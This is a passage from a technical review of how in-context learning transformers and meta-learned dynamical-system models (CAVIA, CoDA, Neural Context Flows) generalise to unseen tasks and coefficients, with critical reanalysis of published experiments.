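Below the threshold, good performance on new tasks could also be temporary. The small transformers first moved towards ridge regression and then away from it. With more tasks, this turn came later, at a training step roughly proportional to the square root of the number of tasks. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) reproduces this in a simpler model whose training can be calculated. With 10-dimensional inputs and 100 examples per prompt, the loss on new tasks rose during training when there were 10 training tasks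 and fell steadily when there were 100. The training loss fell in both cases, so it did not show that performance on new tasks was getting worse in the first.

### The same split without feature learning

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, show that the change from memorising to generalising does not depend on something special about transformers, such as circuits that form during training. They studied kernel regression, which predicts the answer to a new prompt as a weighted sum of the answers to training prompts. The weights depend on a measure of similarity between prompts that the researcher fixes in advance, so the method cannot learn internal features.

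Their analysis breaks the Bayesian predictor into polynomial terms and works out the order in which kernel regression learns them as the number of training prompts grows. The method starts by predicting with the average of the training tasks. Next it learns a term proportional to

(y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + … + y_L x_L)·x

where L is the number of examples and x is the final input. This term has degree three because it multiplies three quantities from the prompt. If there are many examples and their inputs spread evenly in all directions, the sum in brackets is roughly proportional to w, so the term approximates ridge regression. The remaining terms have higher degrees and depend on finer details of the list of training tasks. They pull the prediction towards the nearest training task.

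Kernel regression therefore generalises partway through learning to memorise. Turnbull and Simon describe the generalising solution as an underfitted version of the memorising one. The degree-three term also explains why an unfinished fit can extrapolate. If every y in the prompt doubles, the prediction doubles too, even if no training task had such a large w. The unfinished fit behaves like the linear model of sine waves, whose output grew in proportion to its context.

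They tested this in a network whose internal features stay random and fixed, as in a reservoir computer. They trained it on only four tasks, which were three-dimensional vectors chosen to have zero mean and equal variance in every direction. Four such vectors must be the corners of a regular tetrahedron. The test tasks came from a normal distribution, and fewer than a fifth of them fall inside the tetrahedron, so the test was mostly extrapolation. The network began to learn the degree-three term after about a million prompts. Once it had learned the term, it predicted new tasks almost perfectly, and it still showed no sign of memorisation after a billion prompts.

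The approximation is less accurate when prompts are short. With L examples in d dimensions, the degree-three term captures a fraction L/(L + d + 1) of the ideal solution. This is 96% for the 96 three-dimensional examples in the four-task experiment, but only 64% for 16 examples in eight dimensions.

Turnbull and Simon also tested their account on ordinary 12-layer transformers with 256 training tasks in eight dimensions. They gave each list of tasks the same average and the same variance in every direction but changed its kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are. Transformers trained on an ordinary random list approached ridge regression and then began to memorise. Memorisation began later when the excess kurtosis was 30% of its usual size, and did not begin during training when it was zero. So 256 tasks can be enough if their statistics are close to those of a normal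 distribution, though random lists needed many thousands in Raventós and colleagues' experiments. Long random lists work partly because their statistics get closer to normal as they grow.

The two accounts differ on what happens with unlimited training. Kernel theory predicts that a model trained on any finite list of tasks will eventually memorise them. Raventós and colleagues trained small transformers four times longer than usual and found that the threshold did not move, but the predicted delay before memorisation can be far longer than that.

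Feature learning still affects how efficiently a model generalises. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compares kernel methods with feature-learning models on tasks where y is a nonlinear function of w·x. Training on more varied tasks narrowed the performance gap between familiar and new tasks for both. However, the kernel method became worse on its training tasks as a result, while the feature learner mainly improved on new ones.

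One network can also contain both the memorising and the generalising solution. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, examined the internal representations of small transformers. For tasks from the training distribution, the network took a weighted average of stored task vectors, with non-negative weights, as the Bayesian predictor does. For tasks outside it, the representations lay in directions nearly perpendicular to those vectors.

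### When test tasks vary in other directions than training tasks

Training tasks may vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. In *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) calculate how this affects the error on test tasks that vary differently. They use linear attention, a simplified transformer layer whose error has an exact formula in high dimensions. The vectors that define the training and test tasks come from normal distributions with covariance matrices C_train and C_test, which describe how much the vectors vary in each direction.

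The error is the sum of two terms. One depends on the test tasks only through their overall size. The other, the misalignment term, is the average product of C_test with a matrix K, which has the same principal directions as C_train but is largest along those in which the training tasks vary least. The error is therefore high when test tasks vary mainly in directions in which the training tasks barely varied.

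A rough version of the measure replaces K with the inverse of C_train. Suppose tasks have two dimensions and the training variances are 1.8 and 0.2. If the test tasks have the same variances, the rough measure is 1. If all their variance lies in the first direction, the measure falls to 0.56, and if all of it lies in the second, the measure rises to 5. The total variance of the test tasks is 2 in all three cases.

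Letey and colleagues then trained an ordinary two-layer transformer on 20-dimensional tasks and tested it on many distributions. Its errors had a rank correlation of 0.99 with their measure. The correlation was 0.96 for the rough version of the measure and 0.39 for a general-purpose similarity measure, which does not single out the weak directions.

Adding training tasks can increase the error when test tasks lie mainly in directions that are weak in the training distribution, probably because the model learns more accurately that those directions hardly matter. With few training tasks, training on a distribution more concentrated in a few main directions than the test distribution can work better than training on the test distribution itself. This benefit disappears as the number of tasks grows, and too much concentration is harmful.

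In the extreme case, the training tasks do not vary in some directions. Takanami, Takahashi and Kabashima (2026) analyse this case in *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks In-Context*, using linear attention trained on tasks whose weight vectors w all lie in a smaller subspace. The main part of the model's prediction comes from a rough estimate of w, which it projects onto the subspace. If all training vectors lie in the horizontal plane and the true w is (1, 1, 1), the projected estimate tends to (1, 1, 0), and more examples cannot recover the missing entry. The projection helps on familiar tasks because it removes errors that point out of the plane.

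Finite training data add two kinds of noise to the prediction. One is smaller when the task resembles the training tasks, and the other grows with the part of w that lies outside the subspace. Takanami and colleagues find that when there are enough training tasks for the model to exploit the subspace fully, accuracy on tasks inside it trades off against robustness to tasks outside it.

### Training on part of a sphere

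In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the space of tasks a transformer must see before it can handle the rest, which none of the experiments above shows directly. In their experiments, every w is a vector of length 1 in 10 dimensions, so each task is a point on a sphere. They chose one point as the pole and trained only on tasks within an angle φ of it, a region called a spherical cap. An angle of 15° gives a small cap, 90° gives half the sphere, and 180° gives all of it.

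The experiment used twelve transformers, each trained with a different φ, from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°. Each had 10 layers and read 50 examples per prompt. The test tasks came from rings 5° wide at increasing distances from the pole, and the last ring surrounded the opposite pole.

Below about 120°, the transformers predicted well inside their training cap and worse outside it. Above about 120°, the error was low and nearly the same everywhere on the sphere, including the part missing from training. With a noise variance of 0.25, the change came at about 135°.

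This goes beyond what the Bayesian predictor for the cap can do. Goddard and colleagues argue that its estimate must stay within the cap. Strictly, the estimate can lie anywhere in the cap's convex hull, which includes points inside the sphere, but their conclusion still holds. For a 120° cap, the hull ends at a flat face halfway between the centre of the sphere and the opposite pole. The estimate therefore stays at least 0.5 away from that pole, so its squared error there is at least 0.25, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. Transformers trained on caps as small as 45° also generalised to some extent beyond them, though handling the whole sphere required much larger caps.

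Most of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies near its equator, so a 120° cap in 10 dimensions covers about 94% of the surface and leaves only about 6% missing. In three dimensions the cap covers 75%, but Goddard and colleagues found the change at about 120° there too. The angle therefore seems to matter more than the proportion of tasks covered, though nobody has yet explained why the change happens at 120°. Increasing the transformer's depth from two layers to ten did not shift the angle. In Raventós and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the number of tasks needed depended on both the dimension and the network's size.

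To see how the angle and the number of tasks interact, Goddard and colleagues trained 480 models. They combined the twelve angles with ten numbers of training tasks, from 4 to 2,048, and trained each combination four times. They counted a loss as low if it was below 1% of the largest possible loss, and the results fell into three phases:

| Phase | Training tasks | New tasks in the cap | Tasks near the opposite pole |
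|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising | Too few for the size of the cap | High loss | High loss |
| Specialised | Many, from a narrow cap | Low loss | High loss |
| General | Many, from a wide cap | Low loss | Low loss |

The boundary of the general phase ran diagonally across the chart of angle against number of tasks, so neither a wide cap nor many tasks was enough alone. Models trained on wide caps with few tasks did poorly even on new tasks inside the cap, probably because the training tasks were too thinly spread.

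Specialised models had an advantage when examples were scarce because of their narrow prior, and a model that generalises to the whole sphere gives up this advantage. Least squares needs 10 noise-free examples to find a w with 10 entries. With five examples, choosing the shortest w that fits them leaves an average error of 0.5. For a 15° cap, ignoring the examples and always using the pole as w gives an error of at most 0.07. The specialised transformers beat least squares on short prompts from their own cap, but the model with a 15° cap did worse than least squares on long ones. Transformers with caps above 120° performed much like least squares, except that their error did not fall exactly to zero after 10 examples.

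Goddard and colleagues also tested tasks off the surface of the sphere, keeping the angle of the cap but changing the length of w, which had always been 1 in training. Models trained on caps of about 45° or more generalised perfectly to vectors shorter than 1, but not to longer ones. For a 45° cap, vectors much shorter than 1 lie outside the cap's convex hull, so generalising to them was extrapolation. For wide caps, the hull contains much of the ball, so generalising to short vectors is mostly interpolation. A longer w, unlike a shorter one, produces larger values of y than those in training.

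The change from specialised to general models also occurred outside linear regression, at about 135° when the transformer had to sort inputs into two classes. It came at about the same angle when the tasks were small neural networks with a separate sphere for each layer's weights, and at about 60° when all the weights were on a single sphere. A wide cap does not protect a model against every kind of change, though. Goddard and colleagues cite other work in which transformers failed on vectors perpendicular to all the training vectors, and when the relation between the examples and the answer changed.

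### Outputs that stop growing

Longer task vectors and larger values of y cause a different kind of failure. Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024), in *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, trained more than 30 small transformers on noiseless functions of one variable, f(x) = ax + b. In one experiment they drew a, b and x uniformly between −5 and 5, so f(x) in training ranged from −30 to 5 × 5 + 5 = 30. When they tested the largest model on f(x) = 9x, its predictions followed the line up to about 30 and then stayed flat. At x = 4, the true value is 36, but the model predicted about 30.

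Naim and colleagues call these limits boundary values. They applied to the output and not directly to the slope, since the model handled the slope of 9, which was outside the training range, as long as the outputs stayed between −30 and 30. For functions with values much further out, the predictions became erratic but stayed within the limits. Larger models followed a function slightly further before levelling off. When a and b came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a 12-layer model levelled off at about 13.7 on f(x) = 10x, and a 6-layer model at about 12.

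Training on a wider range raised the boundary values but made predictions less precise. A 6-layer model trained on normally distributed coefficients with a standard deviation of 1 had an error that rounded to 0.0 on functions with coefficients of the same size and 50 on functions with coefficients ten times as large. A similar model trained on coefficients between −5 and 5 had errors of 0.02 and 15. Naim and colleagues saw this trade-off between precision and range as a dilemma, and thought it likely that the models memorise the largest and smallest values in their training data.

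In a follow-up, *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025) trace the limit to the network's design. Just before a transformer produces its output, a normalisation step rescales the internal vector to a standard size. The final layer therefore receives a vector from a bounded region however large the inputs are, so its output is bounded too. They prove that no transformer with this step can follow a non-constant polynomial over an unlimited range.

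This is a conditioning failure, because a network with a bounded output would fail even with the right w. When Naim and colleagues trained a model from scratch without the final normalisation, its output was no longer bounded, but the error still rose sharply as the coefficients grew. They also found that on unfamiliar tasks attention can concentrate on a few of the examples, so that the rest barely affect the prediction. That looks more like an inference failure, since the model no longer uses the information that identifies the function. Longer training, a wider training range and other ways of encoding the numbers changed the size of the errors but not the pattern. Shrinking each prompt's outputs to a standard size and enlarging the prediction afterwards should have kept the numbers in the familiar range, but it didn't help enough.

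The table gives the 12-layer transformers' errors in the two papers on linear functions, as a percentage of the error from always predicting zero. Each row multiplies the typical coefficient size by the given factor.

| Coefficients compared with training | Naim and colleagues, 2024 (normal distribution) | Naim and colleagues, 2025 (uniform distribution) |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as large | about 0 | 2 |
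| 3 times | 2 | 16 |
| 5 times | 6 | 39 |
| 10 times | 37 | 61 |

The normal distribution occasionally produces large coefficients, while the uniform distribution produces none above its limit, which may be why the errors in the 2024 experiments rose later. At ten times the training size, simple methods did far better than the transformer. In the 2024 experiments, averaging the outputs of the three examples nearest to the new x gave a squared error of 4.0, against 73.5 for the transformer. In the 2025 experiments, a kernel method suited to polynomials had an error of 0.0023, against the transformer's 27.

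### Whether the failures contradict the earlier results

Garg and colleagues concluded that their transformer performed reasonably well on prompts unlike those in training, while Naim and colleagues found a sharp collapse in performance. The results differ mostly because the two studies changed different things.

In most of their tests, Garg and colleagues kept the average size of the inputs the same as in training. They stretched the inputs along some directions, added noise to the outputs, or restricted the example inputs to one pattern of signs and gave the final x a different one. In the test with fixed signs, the error after 40 examples was 0.004, compared with 0.0006 on ordinary prompts. With stretched inputs, the transformer matched least squares for the first ten examples and then stopped improving. None of these changes made w longer than in training.

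They also changed the scale, multiplying either w or all the inputs by 1/3, 1/2, 2 or 3. These are the errors after 40 examples:

| Factor | w multiplied | Inputs multiplied |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.0012 | 0.30 |
| 1/2 | 0.0008 | 0.013 |
| 1 (as in training) | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 0.0016 | 0.043 |
| 3 | 0.0278 | 0.58 |

When w is three times as long, the error in Garg and colleagues' tests is at most about 3% of the error from always predicting zero. In 2024, Naim and colleagues found 2% at the same factor, and their transformer failed only at larger factors, which Garg and colleagues did not test. The two sets of results on changes to w are therefore compatible, and "graceful degradation" describes the error at smaller factors, before it rises steeply.

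The right-hand column of the table shows a failure that boundary values cannot explain. Without noise, tripling the inputs produces the same values of y as tripling w, because y = w·x. Yet the error was about 20 times larger when the inputs were tripled. With a factor of 1/3, it was 250 times larger, even though the outputs were smaller than usual and no upper limit could have mattered. Unfamiliar input sizes must therefore disrupt the transformer in some other way. Attention is a plausible cause, because it computes its weights from the numbers in the prompt, including the inputs, and Naim and colleagues saw those weights collapse onto a few examples.

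More varied training inputs may help. Goddard and colleagues also reversed their experiment, drawing tasks from the whole sphere and inputs from a cap. The transformers again changed from specialised to general, at about 105°, though less clearly than when the tasks were varied. That experiment varied only the direction of the inputs, so it does not show whether a wider range of input sizes would have prevented the errors at factors of 1/3 and 3.

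## Predator–prey and chemical models with unseen coefficients

In linear regression, a model with the right context can compute the answer in one step. A model of a dynamical system instead learns the rates at which the system changes and runs in closed loop to predict a trajectory. The usual first test is the Lotka–Volterra model, which describes a population of prey, x, and a population of predators, y:

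dx/dt = αx − βxy

dy/dt = δxy − γy

In the predator–prey equations, prey multiply at rate α and predators die off at rate γ. The coefficient β sets how fast predators eat prey, and δ sets how fast predators multiply as a result. Kirchmeyer and colleagues fixed α and γ at 0.5 and let β and δ each take the values 0.5, 0.75 and 1, which gave nine training environments with four recordings each. After meta-training, the model received one recording from an environment with new coefficients and had to predict 32 others that started from different population sizes.

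Substituting u = δx and v = βy turns the equations into du/dt = αu − uv and dv/dt = uv − γv, which don't contain β or δ. These coefficients only set the units for counting the animals, so every environment with positive β and δ has the same kind of cycle. The rates are also linear in β and δ, since each coefficient multiplies the fixed expression xy. As with the sine waves, the dynamics in every environment combine the same few fixed functions.

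### Three ways to fit a context

CAVIA feeds the context to the network as extra inputs alongside the state. During meta-training, an inner loop sets each environment's context to zero and updates it with a few gradient steps while the weights stay fixed. An outer loop then updates the weights to improve predictions made with those contexts. Adaptation to a new environment uses only the inner loop.

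Suppose the predator model is dy/dt = c·xy − 0.5y, with c as the context, and the only data point has xy = 2 in an environment where δ is 0.75. The squared error is (2c − 1.5)². Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 moves c from 0 to 0.6, then to 0.72 and 0.744. If the inner loop takes only one step, c stops at 0.6, and the outer loop must find weights that predict well from contexts that have not converged. The outer loop must also differentiate through every inner step, so memory use grows with the number of steps.

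CAVIA passes the context to the network as extra inputs, which limits its influence. Kirchmeyer and colleagues show that this is equivalent to shifting the first layer's biases, so the context leaves every other parameter unchanged. In CoDA, the parameters for environment e are θₑ = θ_c + Wξₑ, so the context ξₑ can change all of them.

The justification for using only one or two context entries is a low-rank argument. The gradient of the loss at the shared weights θ_c, which shows how to change the weights to reduce an environment's error, depends linearly on that environment's true rates of change. In the predator–prey model, these rates are a fixed part plus β times one function plus δ times another, so the gradient has the form v₀ + βv₁ + δv₂, with the same three vectors for every environment. The gradients of any two environments therefore differ only along v₁ and v₂, however many weights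 the network has.

The argument covers only the gradient at one point, and the best weights may lie some distance away. It also assumes that each environment's loss averages over the same states and that the rates are linear in the varying coefficients. For a model of yeast metabolism whose rates are not linear in those coefficients, Kirchmeyer and colleagues checked the gradients numerically and still found only three main directions, one of them far stronger than the others.

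CoDA's error also depends on which weights the context can change. On the predator–prey training environments, the error was 1.27 × 10⁻⁵ when CoDA adapted only the last layer and 1.52 × 10⁻⁵ when it adapted every layer. On yeast, adapting only the last layer raised the error from 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ to 28.4 × 10⁻⁴. Changing only the last layer makes the output linear in the context, which suits the predator–prey coefficients β and δ. One of the yeast coefficients appears inside a fraction, so its effect is not linear.

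CoDA also penalises large values in the contexts and in W. This keeps the weights of all environments close to θ_c and leaves fewer wrong solutions that fit a single recording. CoDA worked best with as many context entries as varying coefficients. With fewer entries, it could not represent all the environments, and with more it did slightly worse.

Neural Context Flows (NCF), the method of Nzoyem and colleagues, trains the network to predict each environment from the contexts of others. For environment e and another environment j, it replaces f(x, ξₑ) with a Taylor expansion around ξⱼ:

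f(x, ξⱼ) + ∇f(x, ξⱼ)(ξₑ − ξⱼ)

Here ∇f is the derivative of the network's output with respect to the context. The formula starts from the output at ξⱼ and follows a straight line to ξₑ. A second-order version adds a term for curvature. If the context were a single number c and the output were c², a first-order expansion around c = 1 would give 2 at c = 1.5, and a second-order expansion would give the true value, 2.25.

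For each environment, the loss compares the recording with predictions from every point in a small pool of expansion points, usually two to four. Training therefore favours networks whose output varies smoothly with the context. It also pulls the contexts together, because the expansion is accurate only over short distances, while differences between the recordings push the contexts apart.

NCF uses alternating minimisation instead of a nested loop. It updates the weights for a number of steps with the contexts fixed, then the contexts with the weights fixed, and repeats. In the second-order version, a penalty discourages both the weights and the contexts from moving far from their previous values.

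During adaptation, NCF turns off the expansion and fits the new context by gradient descent on f(x, ξ) directly, because sharing information between new environments made the results much worse. Predictions far from the training contexts therefore come from an ordinary network, which has no constraint making it continue the smooth pattern.

LEADS adds the output of a shared network to that of a separate network for each environment instead of using a context vector, so a new environment requires training a new network. In the predator–prey tests of Kirchmeyer and colleagues, LEADS had an error of 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ on the training environments and 47.6 × 10⁻⁵ on new ones, compared with 1.35 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ for CoDA. With ten recordings from each new environment instead of one, the error of LEADS on those environments fell to 19.4 × 10⁻⁵ and that of CoDA only to 1.20 × 10⁻⁵. Since more data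 hardly helped CoDA, little of its remaining error can come from poor inference of the context.

### Contexts that reveal the coefficients

Under some conditions, a latent context determines the true coefficients up to an affine map, which is a linear map plus a constant. Blanke and Lelarge (2024) proved such a result in *Interpretable Meta-Learning of Physical Systems* for models whose output is affine in the context. Suppose the true rates at some state are Pc + p, where c holds the coefficients, and the model's rates are Aξ + a. If the model fits every environment exactly, then

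Pc + p = Aξ + a

When each coefficient has a separate effect on the rates, one can solve this for c to get c = Qξ + q, where Q and q are the same for every environment. In the predator–prey model, β and δ have separate effects as long as both species are present. If either species is extinct, xy is zero and the data carry no information about β or δ.

Suppose the environments with (β, δ) equal to (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) received the contexts (0, 0), (2, 1) and (1, 3). These pairs determine the affine map from contexts to coefficients, β = 0.5 + 0.3ξ₁ − 0.1ξ₂ and δ = 0.5 − 0.1ξ₁ + 0.2ξ₂. If adaptation to a new system gives the context (3.75, 5), its coefficients are β = δ = 1.125. Both values lie outside the training range, but a model that is affine in its context everywhere would represent the system exactly.

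An affine map also takes convex hulls to convex hulls. When contexts and coefficients have the same number of entries, a system inside the training range therefore has a context inside the hull of the training contexts, and the mismatch in the (g, g²) example cannot occur. The result covers only how the rates depend on the context, so the network must still have learned the right rates for every state the new system visits.

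Nzoyem and colleagues extend the result to NCF, whose network need not be affine in the context. They argue that if training with first-order expansions reaches zero loss, the network must be affine in a region containing all the training contexts. Their proof assumes that each expansion is exact throughout that region, but the loss enforces this only at the training contexts. For example, the function ξ + sin²(πξ) has the same values and slopes as the straight line ξ at the contexts 0, 1 and 2, so it would give zero loss, but it differs from the line by 1 halfway between them. So the affine relation holds at the training contexts, but at new ones it depends on the network being smooth.

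With two-entry contexts, a linear fit to the nine predator–prey training environments also recovered β and δ fairly well for the four new environments. When Nzoyem and colleagues added noise to the recordings, the estimates stayed recognisable inside the training range but became clearly worse outside it at the highest noise level.

The two groups disagree about how accurately CoDA estimates the coefficients. In the NCF experiments, the mean squared error of its estimates was 0.0157, so a typical estimate was off by about 0.125 on coefficients between 0.625 and 1.125. Kirchmeyer and colleagues report average errors of 0.15% inside the training hull and 0.73% outside it. They also prove that CoDA can identify the coefficients when the context vector is short, and suggest that this condition explains why the estimates get worse far from the training environments.

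### Interpolating between gravities

Nzoyem and colleagues tested interpolation on the pendulum. They trained on 25 evenly spaced gravities from 2 to 24, with four recordings each, then adapted to gravities of 10.25 and 14.75 from one recording each and measured the mean squared error.

| Model | Training gravities | New gravities |
|---|---|---|
| One network for all gravities | 0.949 | 115 |
| One network per gravity | 0.018 | 0.459 |
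| NCF | 0.010 | 0.000036 |

An error of 115 is far larger than the swings, so the context-free network's predictions must have diverged. NCF adapted to each gravity in about half a minute, while training a separate network took almost six minutes. With up to 12 recordings per gravity, however, the separate networks outperformed NCF on the training gravities.

This was a very easy interpolation test. The training gravities are 22/24 ≈ 0.917 apart, so the tenth is 2 + 9 × 0.917 = 10.25, which is one of the two "new" values. The other, 14.75, is 0.08 below a training value of 14.83, and the periods at these two gravities differ by about 0.3%. Both test values lie near the middle of the range, which may be why NCF's error on them was about 280 times lower than on the training gravities. The experiment shows that one recording is enough to find a context, but it provides little evidence of how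 the network behaves between widely spaced gravities.

### Six systems, mostly interpolated

The main comparison covers six systems, four of which come from the CoDA experiments: Lotka–Volterra, a seven-chemical model of yeast metabolism, the Gray–Scott equations for reacting and spreading chemicals, and the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Nzoyem and colleagues added the Brusselator on an 8 × 8 grid and the Sel'kov model, a two-chemical description of yeast metabolism. They gave the methods similar numbers of weights and one recording per new environment.

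Each pair of numbers in the table gives the mean squared error first on the training environments, then on the new ones. NCF here means the second-order version. The last column shows how many of the new environments have coefficients inside the training range.

| System (unit of error) | CAVIA | CoDA | NCF | New environments inside the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lotka–Volterra (10⁻⁵) | 91.0, 120.1 | 1.40, 2.19 | 1.68, 1.99 | 1 of 4 |
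| Yeast (10⁻⁴) | 64.0, 463.4 | 5.06, 4.22 | 3.33, 2.83 | 4 of 4 |
| Sel'kov (10⁻³) | 979, 859 | 156, 8.28 | 6.42, 2.03 | 4 of 6 |
| Brusselator (10⁻¹) | 21.9, 22.6 | 25.4, 19.5 | 3.46, 3.77 | 4 of 12 |
| Gray–Scott (10⁻³) | 69.9, 68.0 | 1.23, 0.75 | 6.15, 3.40 | 4 of 4 |
| Navier–Stokes (10⁻³) | 128, 126 | 7.69, 7.08 | 2.92, 2.79 | 4 of 4 |

NCF has the lowest error on new environments in five systems, and CoDA has the lowest on Gray–Scott. In two of the five, NCF's lead over CoDA is within the spread between training runs. On Lotka–Volterra the errors were 1.99 ± 0.31 for NCF and 2.19 ± 0.78 for CoDA, and on yeast they were 2.83 ± 0.23 and 4.22 ± 4.21.

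Nzoyem and colleagues present these results as extrapolation, but 21 of the 34 new environments lie inside the training range. The yeast, Gray–Scott and Navier–Stokes tests contain no extrapolation. In the Navier–Stokes test, for example, the new viscosities lie exactly halfway between the training ones. (One printed Gray–Scott coefficient is about ten times too large, almost certainly a misprint, because Kirchmeyer and colleagues show a test trajectory with the smaller value.) CoDA also did better on the new environments than on the training ones in five systems, and NCF did so in four. In the interpolated tests, this is probably because the new values avoid the edges of the range, where a fit is often worst.

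The Brusselator test involves the most extrapolation, with eight of its twelve new environments outside the range of the listed training values. Nzoyem and colleagues write that they kept the system out of the oscillating regime. But oscillation begins at b = 1 + a², which is at most 2.9 for the values they list, and b is never below 3.1, so all the environments oscillate and the test stays within one regime. NCF has a large lead here, but its average percentage error on the new environments was still 22%.

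The results for the older methods depend heavily on which group ran them. These are the errors on new environments in the four systems both groups tested, in the same units as above.

| System | CAVIA, Kirchmeyer and colleagues | CAVIA, Nzoyem and colleagues | CoDA, Kirchmeyer and colleagues | CoDA, Nzoyem and colleagues | NCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lotka–Volterra | 6.26 | 120.1 | 1.24 | 2.19 | 1.99 |
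| Yeast | 2.37 | 463.4 | 1.86 | 4.22 | 2.83 |
| Gray–Scott | 1.62 | 68.0 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 3.40 |
| Navier–Stokes | 2.60 | 126.4 | 0.97 | 7.08 | 2.79 |

CAVIA's errors were between 19 and about 200 times higher in the later experiments. CoDA's original errors are lower than NCF's in all four systems. The two groups used different network sizes and training settings, so the table doesn't prove that CoDA is better. But it shows that the ranking in these four systems is unsettled, and that CAVIA's very poor results reflect one implementation more than the general approach of fitting a context by gradient steps.

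NCF can also estimate its uncertainty by expanding around different contexts to produce several predictions. A wide spread between them could indicate that a system is unfamiliar. If the spread were well calibrated, nearly all true values would fall within three standard deviations of the average prediction. In new environments, 95% did for the Sel'kov model and 78% for Lotka–Volterra, but only 12% for Gray–Scott and 11% for Navier–Stokes, so a narrow spread does not show that a prediction is right.

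### Error maps for predator–prey systems

Four test environments give little information about where a model starts to fail, so both groups also mapped the error over a grid of β and δ. Nzoyem and colleagues adapted NCF to 625 environments around the nine training ones. The average percentage error was below 2% almost everywhere but rose to about 15% in the lower right corner of the map.

Kirchmeyer and colleagues used 2,601 environments, with β and δ between 0.25 and 1.25. About three quarters of them lie outside the training hull. CoDA's error was very low inside the hull, still low in a band around it, and higher beyond that band. In plots for four of these environments, the predicted cycles followed the true ones closely.

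Nzoyem and colleagues conclude that the low-error area is much larger for NCF than for CoDA. But they compared their map with CoDA's published figure instead of running both methods on the same grid, so this is weaker evidence than the results from the four shared test environments, where the two methods were about equal.

The map also depends on the error measure. When Nzoyem and colleagues plotted squared error on the adaptation recordings, the high values lay along the left and bottom edges, not only in the corner. Percentage errors magnify small mistakes when a population is close to zero, while squared errors mostly reflect large populations. Neither map changes sharply at the edge of the hull, which makes sense for a family in which β and δ only change the scale.

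### The Sel'kov model

The Sel'kov model can change its behaviour as well as its scale:

dx/dt = −x + ay + x²y

dy/dt = b − ay − x²y

Here x and y are chemical concentrations, a is fixed at 0.1, and b varies between environments. Nzoyem and colleagues trained on 21 values of b in three groups of seven: from −1 to −0.25, around zero, and from 0.25 to 1. (Negative values have no chemical meaning.) They describe the attractors for the three groups as a repeating cycle, a steady state and another repeating cycle. The six new values were −1.25, −0.65, −0.05, 0.02, 0.6 and 1.2.

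CAVIA did best on the environments near the steady state and missed the cycles. CoDA did about equally badly on all three attractors. First-order NCF also failed, with an error of 677 × 10⁻³ on the new environments. Only second-order NCF had a low error on all six environments, and it too was most accurate near the steady state.

The printed equations imply a more mixed set of attractors. The steady state is at x = b and y = b/(a + b²). A standard stability calculation shows that it is unstable, so that the system cycles around it, only when b⁴ − 0.8b² + 0.11 is negative, or when |b| is between about 0.42 and 0.79. Only three of the seven training values in each outer group fall in that range. At the two extrapolated values, −1.25 and 1.2, the steady state is stable, as it is at the training values ±0.875 and ±1.

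CoDA's error was 156 × 10⁻³ on the training environments but 8.28 × 10⁻³ on the new ones, possibly because several training values lie close to a bifurcation. For instance, b = 0.75 is 0.04 from the upper boundary, so a small error in the learned rates can turn a cycle into a steady state. The new values are all at least 0.14 from a boundary.

The equations are nonlinear in x and y, but b enters them only as a constant added to dy/dt. A network that is correct for one value of b therefore becomes correct for any other if a single constant in its output layer changes. A linear hypernetwork can make that change exactly, which casts doubt on Nzoyem and colleagues' explanation that CoDA fails because its linear hypernetwork is too limited for highly nonlinear systems.

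The difficulty was therefore probably in training rather than in what CoDA can represent. Each recording had only 11 measurements over 40 units of time, or two to three per cycle. Nzoyem and colleagues also report that training on this system was extremely sensitive to the random starting weights, even for NCF. First-order NCF's failure also fits this explanation, since a first-order expansion is exact for a system that is affine in its coefficient.

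Success on the Sel'kov model shows that one network can learn several regimes if it is trained on all of them. None of the tests required the network to predict a regime missing from its training data, which is the harder problem in the Lorenz experiments described next.

### What the Taylor expansion adds

Besides using a Taylor expansion, NCF differs from the other methods by processing the state and the context in two separate small networks before a third network combines them. When Nzoyem and colleagues removed the two small networks from first-order NCF, the pendulum error on new gravities rose more than 5,000-fold, and the Lotka–Volterra error on new environments rose from 7.9 × 10⁻⁵ to 70 × 10⁻⁵, with a very large spread between runs. Removing the Taylor expansion made the Lotka–Volterra results about ten times worse.

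The expansion looked less important in a later re-evaluation. Nzoyem and colleagues trained on a damped oscillator with a different time-varying driving force, such as sin(t), in each environment. Most of the new forces grew faster over time than the training forces, although two of the six also appear in the printed list of training forces. The errors on new environments, in units of 10⁻², were 1.75 ± 0.85 without any expansion, 1.66 ± 0.54 with a first-order expansion, 2.01 ± 1.27 with second-order and 1.91 ± 0.18 with third-order. These ranges overlap. CoDA's error was 17.2, so most of NCF's advantage over CoDA remained without the expansion and must have come from NCF's architecture or training procedure.

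The second-order expansion increased NCF's error in a test designed to break it, on the system dx/dt = x/(1 − c), whose rate grows without limit as c approaches 1. At c = 2.5, the true factor 1/(1 − c) is −0.67, but a second-order expansion around c = 1.25 gives −84. NCF's error on the test values was 11.0 × 10⁻⁴ with the expansion and 1.16 × 10⁻⁴ without it. Even the larger error is modest, perhaps because NCF does not have to use c itself as the context. If it learned a context proportional to 1/(1 − c), the system would be linear in that context and the expansion would be exact.

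In this test, the model was trained on seven values of c from 1.25 to 8.75 and tested on values up to 18.75, about twice the training maximum. But the rate depends on c through 1/(1 − c), which ran from −4 to −0.13 in training and reached only −0.06 in the test, exceeding the training range by about 2% of its width. How far a test extrapolates can thus depend on which of several equivalent parameters is used to describe the system.

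In a third experiment, NCF learned to steer a simple linear system to a target position. The training targets had coordinates between −1 and 1, and the test targets between −2 and 2. A first-order expansion gave the lowest error on the test targets. The re-evaluation concludes that higher-order expansions do not necessarily improve generalisation, and that the method suits smooth physical systems better than tasks such as filling in missing parts of images.

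### Adapting larger models with fewer weights

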